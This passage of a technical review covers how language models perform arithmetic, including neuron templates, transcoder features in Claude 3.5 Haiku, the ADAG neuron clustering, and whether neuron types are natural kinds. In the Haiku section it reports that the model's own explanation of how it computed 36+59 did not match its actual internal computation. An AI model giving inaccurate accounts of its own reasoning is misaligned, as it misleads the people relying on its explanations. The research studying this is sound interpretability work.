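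Other remainders don't fit into the units, tens and hundreds groups. Divisibility by 4 depends on the last two digits, and divisibility by 8, as in neuron 1647, depends on the last three. For 7 and 9, knowing one digit tells you little about the remainder. For example, 8, 18, 28, 38, 48, 58 and 68 all end in 8, but each leaves a different remainder when divided by 7. A neuron that responded to exactly the multiples of 7 would therefore score close to zero for all three positions and belong to no group. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how many neurons match their templates for 7 and 9.

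Ranges are also difficult, unless they cover exactly one hundreds digit, like 900 to 999. An idealised version of neuron 12439, fully active for differences from 150 to 179 and otherwise inactive, responds only when the hundreds digit is 1 and the tens digit is 5, 6 or 7. If all digit pairs that avoid borrowing are equally common, its Fisher score is about 0.22 for both hundreds and tens, well below the lowest threshold of 0.4. The real neuron could score higher, since its activation may rise and fall more gradually. A range such as 280 to 310 is even harder to explain by digits, because 299 and 301 are only 2 apart but differ in all three digits.

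Digit groups can therefore account for part of the catalogue, but the researchers would need to run both sorting methods on the same neurons to find out how much. They also tested only addition and subtraction. In multiplication, a digit of the answer depends on several pairs of digits, so separate groups would be less useful.

### Whole numbers or single digits

The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic* states that digit-position circuits exist regardless of tokenization, but the appendix shows that the groups differ between models that tokenize numbers differently. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so for 347+231 it first has to output only the 5 of 578. After the operands arrive in layer 28, its hundreds group contains 70 to 90% of the neurons in each layer. The tens group is large only up to layer 31, and there is no units group. The models that must produce all three digits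 at once therefore have three groups, while Gemma has one main group for the digit it is about to write.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested whether the format of the answer causes this difference. Language models normally use the same tokens for input and output, so the researchers trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokens separately. They wrote numbers with the units first, so that a model writing single digits could produce each digit without first computing a later one.

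When the model had to output a whole number, probes at the equals sign could read all three digits of the result by the last layer. When it had to output single digits, the probes could read only the units digit, and their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. Both results held whether the input consisted of whole numbers or digits.

The paper also describes performance as largely independent of the input format, but its figures don't fully support this. Among the best checkpoints of models that output whole numbers, those that read single digits solved 98.9% of sums, compared with 85.3% for those that read whole numbers.

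With numbers in the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the right. When Baeumel and colleagues trained models on numbers in this order, later digits became partly readable even in models that output one digit at a time. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 11% to 29% with single-digit input and from 12% to 69% with whole-number input. Carries may also be why Gemma has a tens group for a few layers.

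Looking ahead by one digit often determines the carry, but not always. In 447+453, the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry into the hundreds depends on the units. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models fail in exactly the cases where one digit of lookahead can't determine the carry. These cases are more common when adding more than two numbers.

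## Claude 3.5 Haiku: lookup-table features and groups made by hand or by algorithm

The studies so far sorted neurons, the units that a model already has. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an account of addition that uses learned units instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

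### From neurons to features

The method depends on a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, read the model's state at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

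Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both approximation errors and active features, so the transcoder learns to use few features at a time. A language model's training has no penalty on active neurons, and the model probably represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

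Transcoders imitate a model's MLPs imperfectly. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised error of 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of a smaller research model with its transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

To study a single prompt, they therefore add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and keep the model's attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

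$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection for that prompt. The network of these contributions is called an attribution graph. Pruning it to the most influential features typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by a fifth.

### The features behind 36+59

The main arithmetic example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature responds to, the researchers plotted its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku solves every one of them. These operand plots work like the activation maps of neurons, and the classes of features differ in the shapes they produce. In idealised form, the shapes are:

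| Class | Example for 36+59 | Shape on the operand plot |
|---|---|---|
| Operand, last digit | Add a number ending in 9 | Thin lines parallel to one axis, ten apart |
| Operand, approximate size | Add a number near 57 | One broad band parallel to one axis |
| Lookup, last digits | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | Separate points in a regular grid |
| Lookup, approximate size | A number near 36 plus one near 60 | One blurred patch |
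| Sum, approximate size | Sum near 92 | One broad diagonal band |
| Sum, last digit | Sum ends in 5 | Thin diagonals, ten apart |
| Sum, last two digits | Sum ends in 95 | Two thin diagonals, at 95 and 195 |

The operand and sum features correspond to the operand and result templates of Nikankin and colleagues, but the lookup features are new. A lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 covers 200 of the 10,000 sums if it responds to both orders, while a feature for sums ending in 5 covers 1,000. The map of neuron 1463 in Llama 3 8B shows a grid similar to a lookup feature's, but the neuron doesn't promote the matching sums as a lookup feature would.

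The graph for 36+59 has two main paths. In one, features for the last digits activate the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which activates "sum ends in 5". In the other, features for the approximate sizes activate the lookup feature for numbers near 36 and 60, which activates "sum near 92". The labels give only rough centres, so 36 and 60 lead to 92 instead of 96. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path of intermediate precision.

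Together, the two results identify 95. Among numbers ending in 5, 95 is 3 away from 92 and the next closest, 85, is 7 away, so the size estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the size estimate already includes it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, however, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so the model's explanation didn't match its computation.

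This division resembles the approximation and classification that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, but they also found some that waves can't describe. One promotes numbers that begin with 9, another promotes numbers that begin with 95, and a third promotes "simple" numbers, meaning small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. The first two make it more plausible that neuron 12469 in Llama 3 8B, which the catalogue couldn't label, responds to leading digits regardless of a number's length.

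### Why adding needs a lookup step

A feature multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and activates if the total is high enough. Ameisen and colleagues show that such a unit can't detect a sum directly from the two operands. Write its total as $f(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)$, with the threshold at zero. Then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature responds to 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also responds to 1+3 or 2+4. No single step of this kind can produce a feature for "sum is 5" that ignores sums of 4 and 6.

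A lookup feature avoids the problem by detecting one combination of digits. A later feature can then collect all the combinations with the same result. The connections between features in the transcoder fit this idea, since features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from those for 6+9 and 7+8, among others.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the lookup feature as responding to both 6+9 and 9+6. The same equation implies that a feature that does this in one step must also respond to 6+6 or 9+9, so either its operand plot has extra points or earlier features have already combined some of the information.

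Llama's neurons don't have this constraint because they multiply two weighted sums of their inputs. Neuron 10297 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, responds whenever one number is even and the other is odd, which a unit that only adds its inputs couldn't do in one step. But a transcoder trained on Llama with the same kind of features as Haiku's would still have the constraint. Finding lookup features in a transcoder is therefore weak evidence that the model's own neurons work by lookup. Ameisen and colleagues link lookup features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder.

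### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features in Haiku itself to the negative of their normal activations. Suppressing the last digit of either number weakened both the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left "sum near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate size of either number weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

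Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model confidently answer 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6+6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Suppressing the lookup feature spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

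These results support two separable paths, but some of them were almost guaranteed. When attention is fixed, the transcoder's weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another, so suppressing a feature should lower the next one along the path. The effects further along and the change in the answer are more informative. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative activations instead. They take this as a sign that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

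### Minutes, costs and journal volumes

The best evidence that the lookup feature performs addition comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues searched public text for passages that activate the feature for 6 and 9. They found these examples, among others:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
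- In a business table, costs grow by about $9,000 a month, and the next figure goes from $26,880 to $35,820. The thousands therefore go from 26 to 35.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

In the last example, the attribution graph contains five features also seen in simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for those founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9+9 ends in 8. This is more convincing than the suppression results because the answer changed to the specific digit implied by the feature's label, but the intervention was on only one citation. For the two tables, the only evidence is that the feature is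 active where such an addition would help.

Feucht and colleagues found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses the same neurons for months, hours and plain sums. The addition is less explicit in the journal example, where the text contains neither the number 1959 nor any request to add. It is still unknown how Haiku determines that it should add here, and what it should add.

A lookup feature can also have different effects depending on the context. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly answers 27. The features for 4+5 promote 9 as an answer, but when the prompt contains a further step, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. A label based on plain sums would leave out this second role.

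### Groups made by hand

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes. Anthropic's researchers simplify the diagrams they publish by combining related features by hand into "supernodes", such as the one for "sum near 92". They group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar connections, depending on the point they want to make about a prompt. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' output vectors or connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

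Ameisen and colleagues call grouping features "inherently somewhat subjective". Lindsey and colleagues choose groups and labels before they measure the effects of interventions, so they can't adjust a group to fit the result. Another researcher might still have grouped the features differently.

Arithmetic makes labelling unusually easy, because the operand plot shows a feature's response to every problem in the set. The researchers made mistakes when they labelled features from examples of ordinary text alone. They thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. These two kinds of feature are hard to tell apart in text, because a number ending in 5 follows in both cases.

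The size of the transcoder also affects which features there are to group. To test how general the features are, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The number of features for "sum ends in 5" may therefore depend partly on how many features the researchers chose to train.

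The diagrams also leave much of the computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues omit features they consider uninteresting, such as those that respond to any maths problem. They deliberately don't measure how much of the answer the remaining groups account for, so 36+59 has no figure to compare with the 0.96 faithfulness of the Llama 3 8B circuit. The method doesn't explain why attention moves particular information, either. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

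Another test suggests that the choice of units can change the types a researcher finds. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. But the most influential transcoder feature for one of the answers promoted years later than about 12, regardless of the starting year. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. They also found features for odd and even numbers, although comparing years doesn't require them. The researchers selected features using a single prompt, which may explain why these thresholds are so close to 11.

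### ADAG: grouping neurons by algorithm

A year after the Anthropic papers, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both the grouping and the labelling in *ADAG* ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs"). They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They had found in earlier work that circuits made of neurons are about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures, after setting weak neuron activations to zero.

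For each prompt, ADAG traces the five highest logits back through the network and keeps the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the logits' total. It then describes each of these neurons with two lists, one of how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation and one of how much the neuron contributes to each of the five logits.

Two neurons count as similar if both lists match. Let $A$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists on one prompt and $B$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is

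$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2A_{ij}^{(c)}B_{ij}^{(c)}}{A_{ij}^{(c)}+B_{ij}^{(c)}}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. With $A=0.9$ and $B=0.1$, it gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons with the same inputs but opposite effects on the answer score 0, as do neurons that never appear in the same circuit.

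A standard method called spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups, so that similarities are strong within each group and weak between groups. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals, 20 for a prompt that elicits harmful medical advice, and 256 for addition.

Their test on state capitals also shows that the boundaries between groups are not sharp. They used the silhouette score, which compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means clean separation and 0 means none. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. One alternative reached 0.27 with 64 groups, but its groups were much less equal in size and more often mixed neurons with opposite effects. They wanted to avoid both problems, so the final grouping partly reflects their preferences.

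Language models write the labels. One set proposes descriptions of a group's inputs and outputs, and another predicts the group's behaviour from each description. The description that gives the best predictions is kept, and Claude Opus 4.6 shortens it to a few words. On hand-made groups from the state capitals task, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65).

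### What the addition groups do

For addition, Arora and colleagues traced the circuits for the same 10,000 sums that Anthropic's researchers used. They looked closely at 18+24=42, whose circuit involves 57 of the 256 groups. The labels include "first operand 13", "correct even sums" and "sums near 83". They tested each group by setting its neurons' activations to zero or doubling them. The table shows the probabilities of 42 and of 18, the model's second most likely answer, for some of the groups.

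| Group | 42, group at zero | 18, group at zero | 42, group doubled | 18, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct large addition | 70.3% | 29.3% | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| Correct even sums | 74.2% | 16.6% | 93.0% | 6.7% |
| First operand echo | 75.4% | 24.4% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Correct even operand sums | 81.2% | 14.1% | 93.0% | 6.7% |
| Sums near 83 | 91.4% | 8.5% | 92.2% | 7.6% |
| Sums near 42 | 93.8% | 5.3% | 89.1% | 10.6% |
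| First operand 13 | 95.7% | 4.2% | 90.2% | 9.5% |
| Sums near 142 | 98.4% | 1.4% | 75.0% | 24.4% |

No group changed the model's most likely answer. For most groups, the probability of 42 stayed between about 90% and 94% in both tests, so the probability without steering is probably in that range. The larger shifts were mostly to or from 18, the first number in the question, rather than a number close to 42. Several of the most influential groups therefore seem to affect whether the model gives the sum or repeats an operand.

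The effect of setting "correct even operand sums" to zero fits that group's label well. It raised 41 to 2.8% and 43 to 1.5%, and these are the two neighbours of 42 with the wrong parity. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar shift after removing two parity neurons from the same family of models. But setting "correct even sums" to zero raised 40 to 7.8% and 44 to 0.6%, which are both even. This group seems to help separate 42 from other even numbers, a role its label doesn't cover.

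Other labels conflict with the results. Removing the "first operand echo" group made the first operand, 18, about three times as likely, so the group seems to prevent the echo rather than promote it. Doubling the "sums near 42" group made 42 slightly less likely. These results come from one sum, and a group may behave differently on others, but they show that a plausible label can be wrong about what a group does.

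These neurons may still be important despite the small effects, because the circuit has 57 groups and the others can make up for the loss of any one. Anthropic's interventions were also stronger, since they reversed activations instead of setting them to zero. A fairer comparison would remove several related ADAG groups at once, such as all those for even sums. On state capitals, single groups did have large effects. Removing one changed the answer for Dallas from Austin to Texas.

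### The machine's groups and the human types

Arora and colleagues conclude that their groups recover the bag of heuristics without supervision. Many labels match familiar templates. "Sums near 83" and "first operand 37-42" are ranges. "Correct even sums" corresponds to a remainder after division by 2, and "first operand X4" to a last digit of 4. "First operand 13" and "sums equaling 123" match templates for a single number. These matches are better evidence for the patterns than the 91% match in Llama 3 8B, because ADAG doesn't start from a list of templates. However, language models write the labels, and they may describe a group in terms of even numbers or digits when a less familiar description would fit better.

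ADAG groups neurons by template, such as "first operand 13" or "first operand 86", but does not combine these groups into a broader type, such as neurons that respond to particular operands. This would be hard to do with ADAG, because neurons that respond to different first operands seldom appear in the same circuit. The five types of Nikankin and colleagues add this second level of classification, based on similarities that a human reader sees between the patterns.

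Some groups have no counterpart among the five types. Sixteen of the 57 have labels that describe suppression, such as "not[sums near 20]" and "not[number 35]". Nikankin and colleagues have no separate type for this, since they look for the answers that a neuron supports. The labels "first operand echo" and "numeric continuation" describe the form of the answer more than the calculation. Another 19 labels begin with "correct", including the uninformative "correct arithmetic", and four groups share the label "not[correct sums]".

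None of the 57 labels describes a lookup of two different last digits, like the one for 6 and 9 in Haiku. The closest is "8X operand pairs", which seems to mean two numbers in the eighties. Llama may need fewer lookup units because its neurons can multiply. But the labeling instructions also forbid the word "lookup" as too vague, so the lack of such labels is weak evidence that Llama has few lookup units.

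Several groups look like fragments of one pattern. "Sums near 83", "sums near 88" and "sums near 90" cover overlapping ranges. "Sums near 42" is active for sums around 40 and around 140, so its label leaves out half of a pattern that repeats every 100. "Sums near 142" may belong to the same pattern, since 42 is less likely when either group is doubled than when that group is set to zero. The addition results use only one setting, 256 groups. Repeating the clustering with 128 and 512 groups would show which groups persist and which merge with their neighbours or split further.

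## One neuron, several descriptions: are the types found or imposed?

ADAG needs no list of templates, but Arora and colleagues still had to decide how many groups it should form. Every other way of sorting arithmetic neurons also requires such choices, starting with what to sort. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in the model's state, an element of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit. The paper attributes these different uses to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

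The main studies of arithmetic made these choices:

| Study | Unit | Grouping rule | Who chose the categories | Causal test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neuron | Overlap with a template | Researchers, from activation maps | Zeroing all neurons with a label | Types limited to patterns people recognise |
| Du and colleagues | Neuron | Weight in a linear classifier | Researchers: ten digits per place | Steering to another digit | Groups have to overlap |
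| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Neuron | Fit to waves of four periods | Partly the data, partly base 10 | Replacing activations with fitted ones | The adding step is missing |
| Feucht and colleagues | Neuron | Where it writes, then its period | The data for short periods, partly base 10 for long ones | Zeroing 28 neurons; steering | One layer, cut-off chosen by eye |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Neuron | Dependence on one digit position | Researchers: units, tens, hundreds | Swapping a group between sums | Groups contain most neurons |
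| Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues | Transcoder feature | Shape on the operand plot | Researchers, by hand | Reversing a group's activations | Subjective grouping |
| Arora and colleagues | Neuron | Similar inputs and outputs | An algorithm | Zeroing or doubling a group | Number of groups set by hand |

The causal tests show that the groups affect the answer, which is half of what researchers usually mean by a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a feature, at a first pass, as a match between something inside the model and a condition outside it that the model uses to carry out a task. Switching neurons off tests whether the model uses them, but it doesn't settle whether the condition they match is "result between 150 and 180" or "close to the crest of a wave at 165", because neurons sorted either way could pass the test.

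### What would make a type natural

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects a division in the world and not just a human interest. Gold is a standard example, and weeds are a standard counterexample because what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that the members of a real kind share many properties besides the ones that define it, whereas white things have nothing in common except their whiteness. Richard Boyd later proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that an underlying mechanism keeps together. His account allows fuzzy borders, such as those between biological species.

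A language model may contain natural kinds even though people built it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls interpretability a natural science whose objects are both artificial and formal. Meta's engineers can read every weight in Llama 3 8B, but training set those weights, so the network may contain divisions that nobody planned.

For arithmetic neurons, four kinds of evidence would support a natural division:

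- There are gaps between the groups. If ranges were separate categories, the neurons' peaks would collect around certain numbers, with few in between.
- Labels survive small changes of method, such as a threshold of 0.55 instead of 0.6, or ranges that start at 5 instead of 0.
- The type predicts something that researchers didn't use to define it, such as which tasks need the neuron, or which wrong answer the model gives without it. This is Mill's condition.
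- A method without human templates arrives at the same groups.

A type could meet some of these conditions and not others. On Boyd's account, for example, a type without clear gaps could still be natural if a common mechanism explained why its members are alike.

### A wave that gets a digit label

A simple calculation, which is not in any of the studies, shows how the matching program can turn a continuous quantity into a category. Suppose that a neuron's contribution to the correct answer is a pure wave in the sum $s$:

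$$C(s)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-p)}{100}\right)$$

The wave peaks at $p$, $p+100$, $p+200$ and so on. With operands from 0 to 300, the sum ends in each pair of digits in 906 additions, except 00, which occurs in 907. The template "tens digit 5" therefore covers 9,060 additions. The program compares these with the neuron's 9,060 strongest prompts, which are the additions whose sums end in the ten pairs of digits nearest the peak.

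If the peak is at 54.5, these endings are 50 to 59 and the score is 1. If it is at 55.5, they are 51 to 60 and the score is 0.9. Each further step of 1 costs another 0.1:

| Peak of the wave | Score for tens digit 5 | Score for tens digit 6 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Tens digit 5 |
| 56.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Tens digit 5 |
| 58.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Tens digit 5 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Neither |
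| 60.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Tens digit 6 |

(With the peak at exactly 60, the endings 55 and 65 tie for the last place on the list. The scores assume that half of each gets in.)

The wave moves by a fiftieth of its period between 58.5 and 60.5. Its label changes from 5 to none to 6, although nothing about the neuron changes abruptly.

The wave that peaks at 60 matches a different template, the one for sums ending in 60, with a perfect score. But its contribution to sums ending in 59 or 61 is only 0.2% lower than to sums ending in 60. With differences this small, slight irregularities in a real neuron could determine which two-digit label it gets, if any.

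Neuron 2919 in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B seems to have two labels for one pattern. It is labeled as a neuron for sums with 6 as their tens digit and as one for sums ending in 64, and its ten strongest tokens all end in 63 or 64. A single wave with a period of 100 and a peak between 63.5 and 64 would get both labels. The actual peak is probably narrower than a single cosine's, since none of the ten tokens ends in 62 or 65, but adding waves with shorter periods could narrow it.

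### One threshold, several levels of strictness

A neuron's score also depends on how many prompts the template covers. Let $c$ be the share of all prompts that fit a template. If a neuron's activation is unrelated to the template, each prompt on the neuron's list fits with probability $c$, so the expected score is $c$. This is about a half for parity, a third for an operand range of 100, and a tenth for a last digit.

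One way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Since the program compares two lists of equal length, it reduces to

$$\kappa=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

where $s$ is the matching score. Kappa is 0 for a chance result and 1 for a perfect match. The table applies it to neurons that just reach the threshold of 0.6. The last column estimates how much higher a neuron's average activation must be on prompts that fit than on the others, in standard deviations, if activations follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Nikankin and colleagues report none of these figures, which follow from the size of the operand grid.

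| Template | Score by chance | Kappa at a score of 0.6 | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand is even | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| First operand from 0 to 100 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Second operand ends in 8 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Identical operands | 0.003 | 0.60 | 3.3 |

A neuron can get a parity label with only a weak preference for even numbers, but it needs a strong preference to get a last-digit label. In multiplication, about three quarters of results are even, so a neuron with no pattern would score about 0.75 on "result is even" and pass. The number of neurons of each type therefore depends partly on how easy that type is to match. Requiring a kappa of 0.5 for every template would treat them more equally, raising the threshold to 0.75 for an even operand and lowering it to 0.55 for a last digit.

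### Periods as real divisions

Periods come closest of all the categories to meeting the four conditions. When Feucht and colleagues clustered their 28 neurons by output vector alone, they recovered the period groups. These groups are at right angles to each other, which is the largest separation this method can measure.

The clustering treats two neurons as similar if their output vectors lie along nearly the same line, in either direction, so two neurons that write at right angles to each other on the same circle count as completely different. If the period-5 group contained only two such directions, the method would have split it. All six neurons ended up together, so some must point in directions in between. There are therefore gaps between periods but probably not between directions within a period, though six neurons are too few to be sure.

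A neuron's period also predicts which tasks it matters for. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found relevant to addition but not to months or weekdays all have long periods. The two neurons with a period of 100, 6721 and 11096, are relevant only to addition, which is the only task with totals above 100.

The 28 neurons mostly keep their importance when the wording changes. For weekday questions of the form "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?", zeroing them reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. When the researchers instead zeroed all the other neurons in that layer, accuracy was 98%. An exception was a question about the time of a flight, where keeping only the 28 reduced accuracy from 39% to 20%, so neurons outside the group must contribute more to that question.

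The evidence is weaker for the periods of 50 and 100, which the researchers chose partly to suit base 10. The base-15 experiment in *Convergent Evolution* showed that even the short periods follow the notation in the training data. People therefore imposed these divisions on the network through the way they write numbers, not through a researcher's templates.

The heuristic types also have some support, because switching off a template's neurons does more damage on sums that fit the template than on other sums. But this is the weakest kind of prediction, because the program selected the neurons for being strong on those same sums.

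### Ten features on a curve

Ranges and tens digits look much more like bins. Neuron 9208 fits at least two overlapping ranges and a tens digit. Of the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses in all three formats, only 31% keep the same set of label families across them. A study of a different counting task shows how discrete units can arise from something continuous.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line. In a dictionary of ten million learned features, the researchers found ten that respond to this count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. If these had been neurons, "range" would have been the obvious label.

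The researchers then averaged the model's state for every count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. At most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths give the count's position between them. The ten features together reproduce the whole curve well, with slight kinks near each feature, like a smooth curve approximated by a few short pieces.

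To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the part of the state in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Both can be accurate, but the features break the computation into many pieces, and they call the added difficulty a "complexity tax". For example, an attention head compares the current count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other. The feature description turns this single rotation into a long list of connections between pairs of ranges.

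They also asked whether the ten ranges are fundamental or only one of many ways to divide the curve. Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, so they call the division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the features develop from a fixed point at the start of the line, where the count is zero.

The ranges are stable, and a method without human templates recovers them, even though the quantity has no gaps. But all these dictionaries came from the same kind of training, which rewards having few active features, so their agreement may show how such training divides a curve more than where the model itself has boundaries. The suggested explanation also doesn't carry over easily to arithmetic, because a circle of period 100 has no starting point, although a range of results could be anchored at zero.

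Neurons also differ from dictionary features because they are part of the model, not something dictionary training creates. Neuron 12439 has a peak and a width however anyone describes it. The researchers add the rounding to "150 to 180" and the grouping of all such neurons into one type.

Labels can also fail to describe what a unit does. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the line-break study on open models and finds similar hill-shaped responses to position. It also reports that automatically written labels often failed to capture the features' role in counting.

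### Choosing the categories before looking inside

To avoid fitting categories to the neurons they have just seen, researchers can write down several candidate categories first. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* did this for questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" It defines heuristics by the task, counting a cue as a heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone gets some pairs wrong. Choosing the larger number is a heuristic because 110 is larger than 1.2, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. Nikankin and colleagues instead started from neurons and defined heuristics by what those neurons respond to.

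The correct rule depends on the sign of a margin:

$$\log r_1-\log r_2+\log u_1-\log u_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the sizes of the units. The researchers fitted linear models to predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer, using different sets of cues. The table gives the share of variation that some of these models explained in new examples, for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. Close pairs are those in which the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

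| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the number difference and of the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Yes-or-no cues predicted the preferences far better than exact differences, but this could be because a linear model can't represent a smooth response that rises and then levels off. A yes-or-no cue approximates such a response, so it could predict well even if the categories have no sharp edges. When the researchers used small neural networks or passed the cues through an S-shaped function, the number and unit differences again did much better on close pairs than the other sets of cues. The study therefore gives better evidence that the language model compares these two quantities than that either has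 a sharp boundary.

Interventions supported the same conclusion. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues had applied to calendar months, to find the parts of the state that correspond to each candidate. Replacing the parts for the number difference and the unit difference changed the model's answers as intended more often than replacing the parts for any alternative. The researchers note that this result doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism, and they didn't sort neurons into types.

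The same design would suit arithmetic neurons. Researchers could treat the five types, the digit positions and the four periods as rival descriptions of one set of neurons, and fit each to part of the activation map. They could then compare how well each predicts the remaining cells, allowing for the number of adjustable parameters. GPT-J would be a good model for this because Nikankin and colleagues have already studied its neurons, as have Kantamneni and Tegmark.

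### Can phase and width replace the labels?

The evidence so far suggests that periods are real divisions in the network, while range and digit labels describe where a neuron's wave peaks (its phase) and how wide its crest is. On this view, a neuron with a period of 2 gets a parity label, one with a period of 10 gets a last-digit label, and one with a period of 100 gets a tens-digit label or, if one crest is stronger than the others, a range label.

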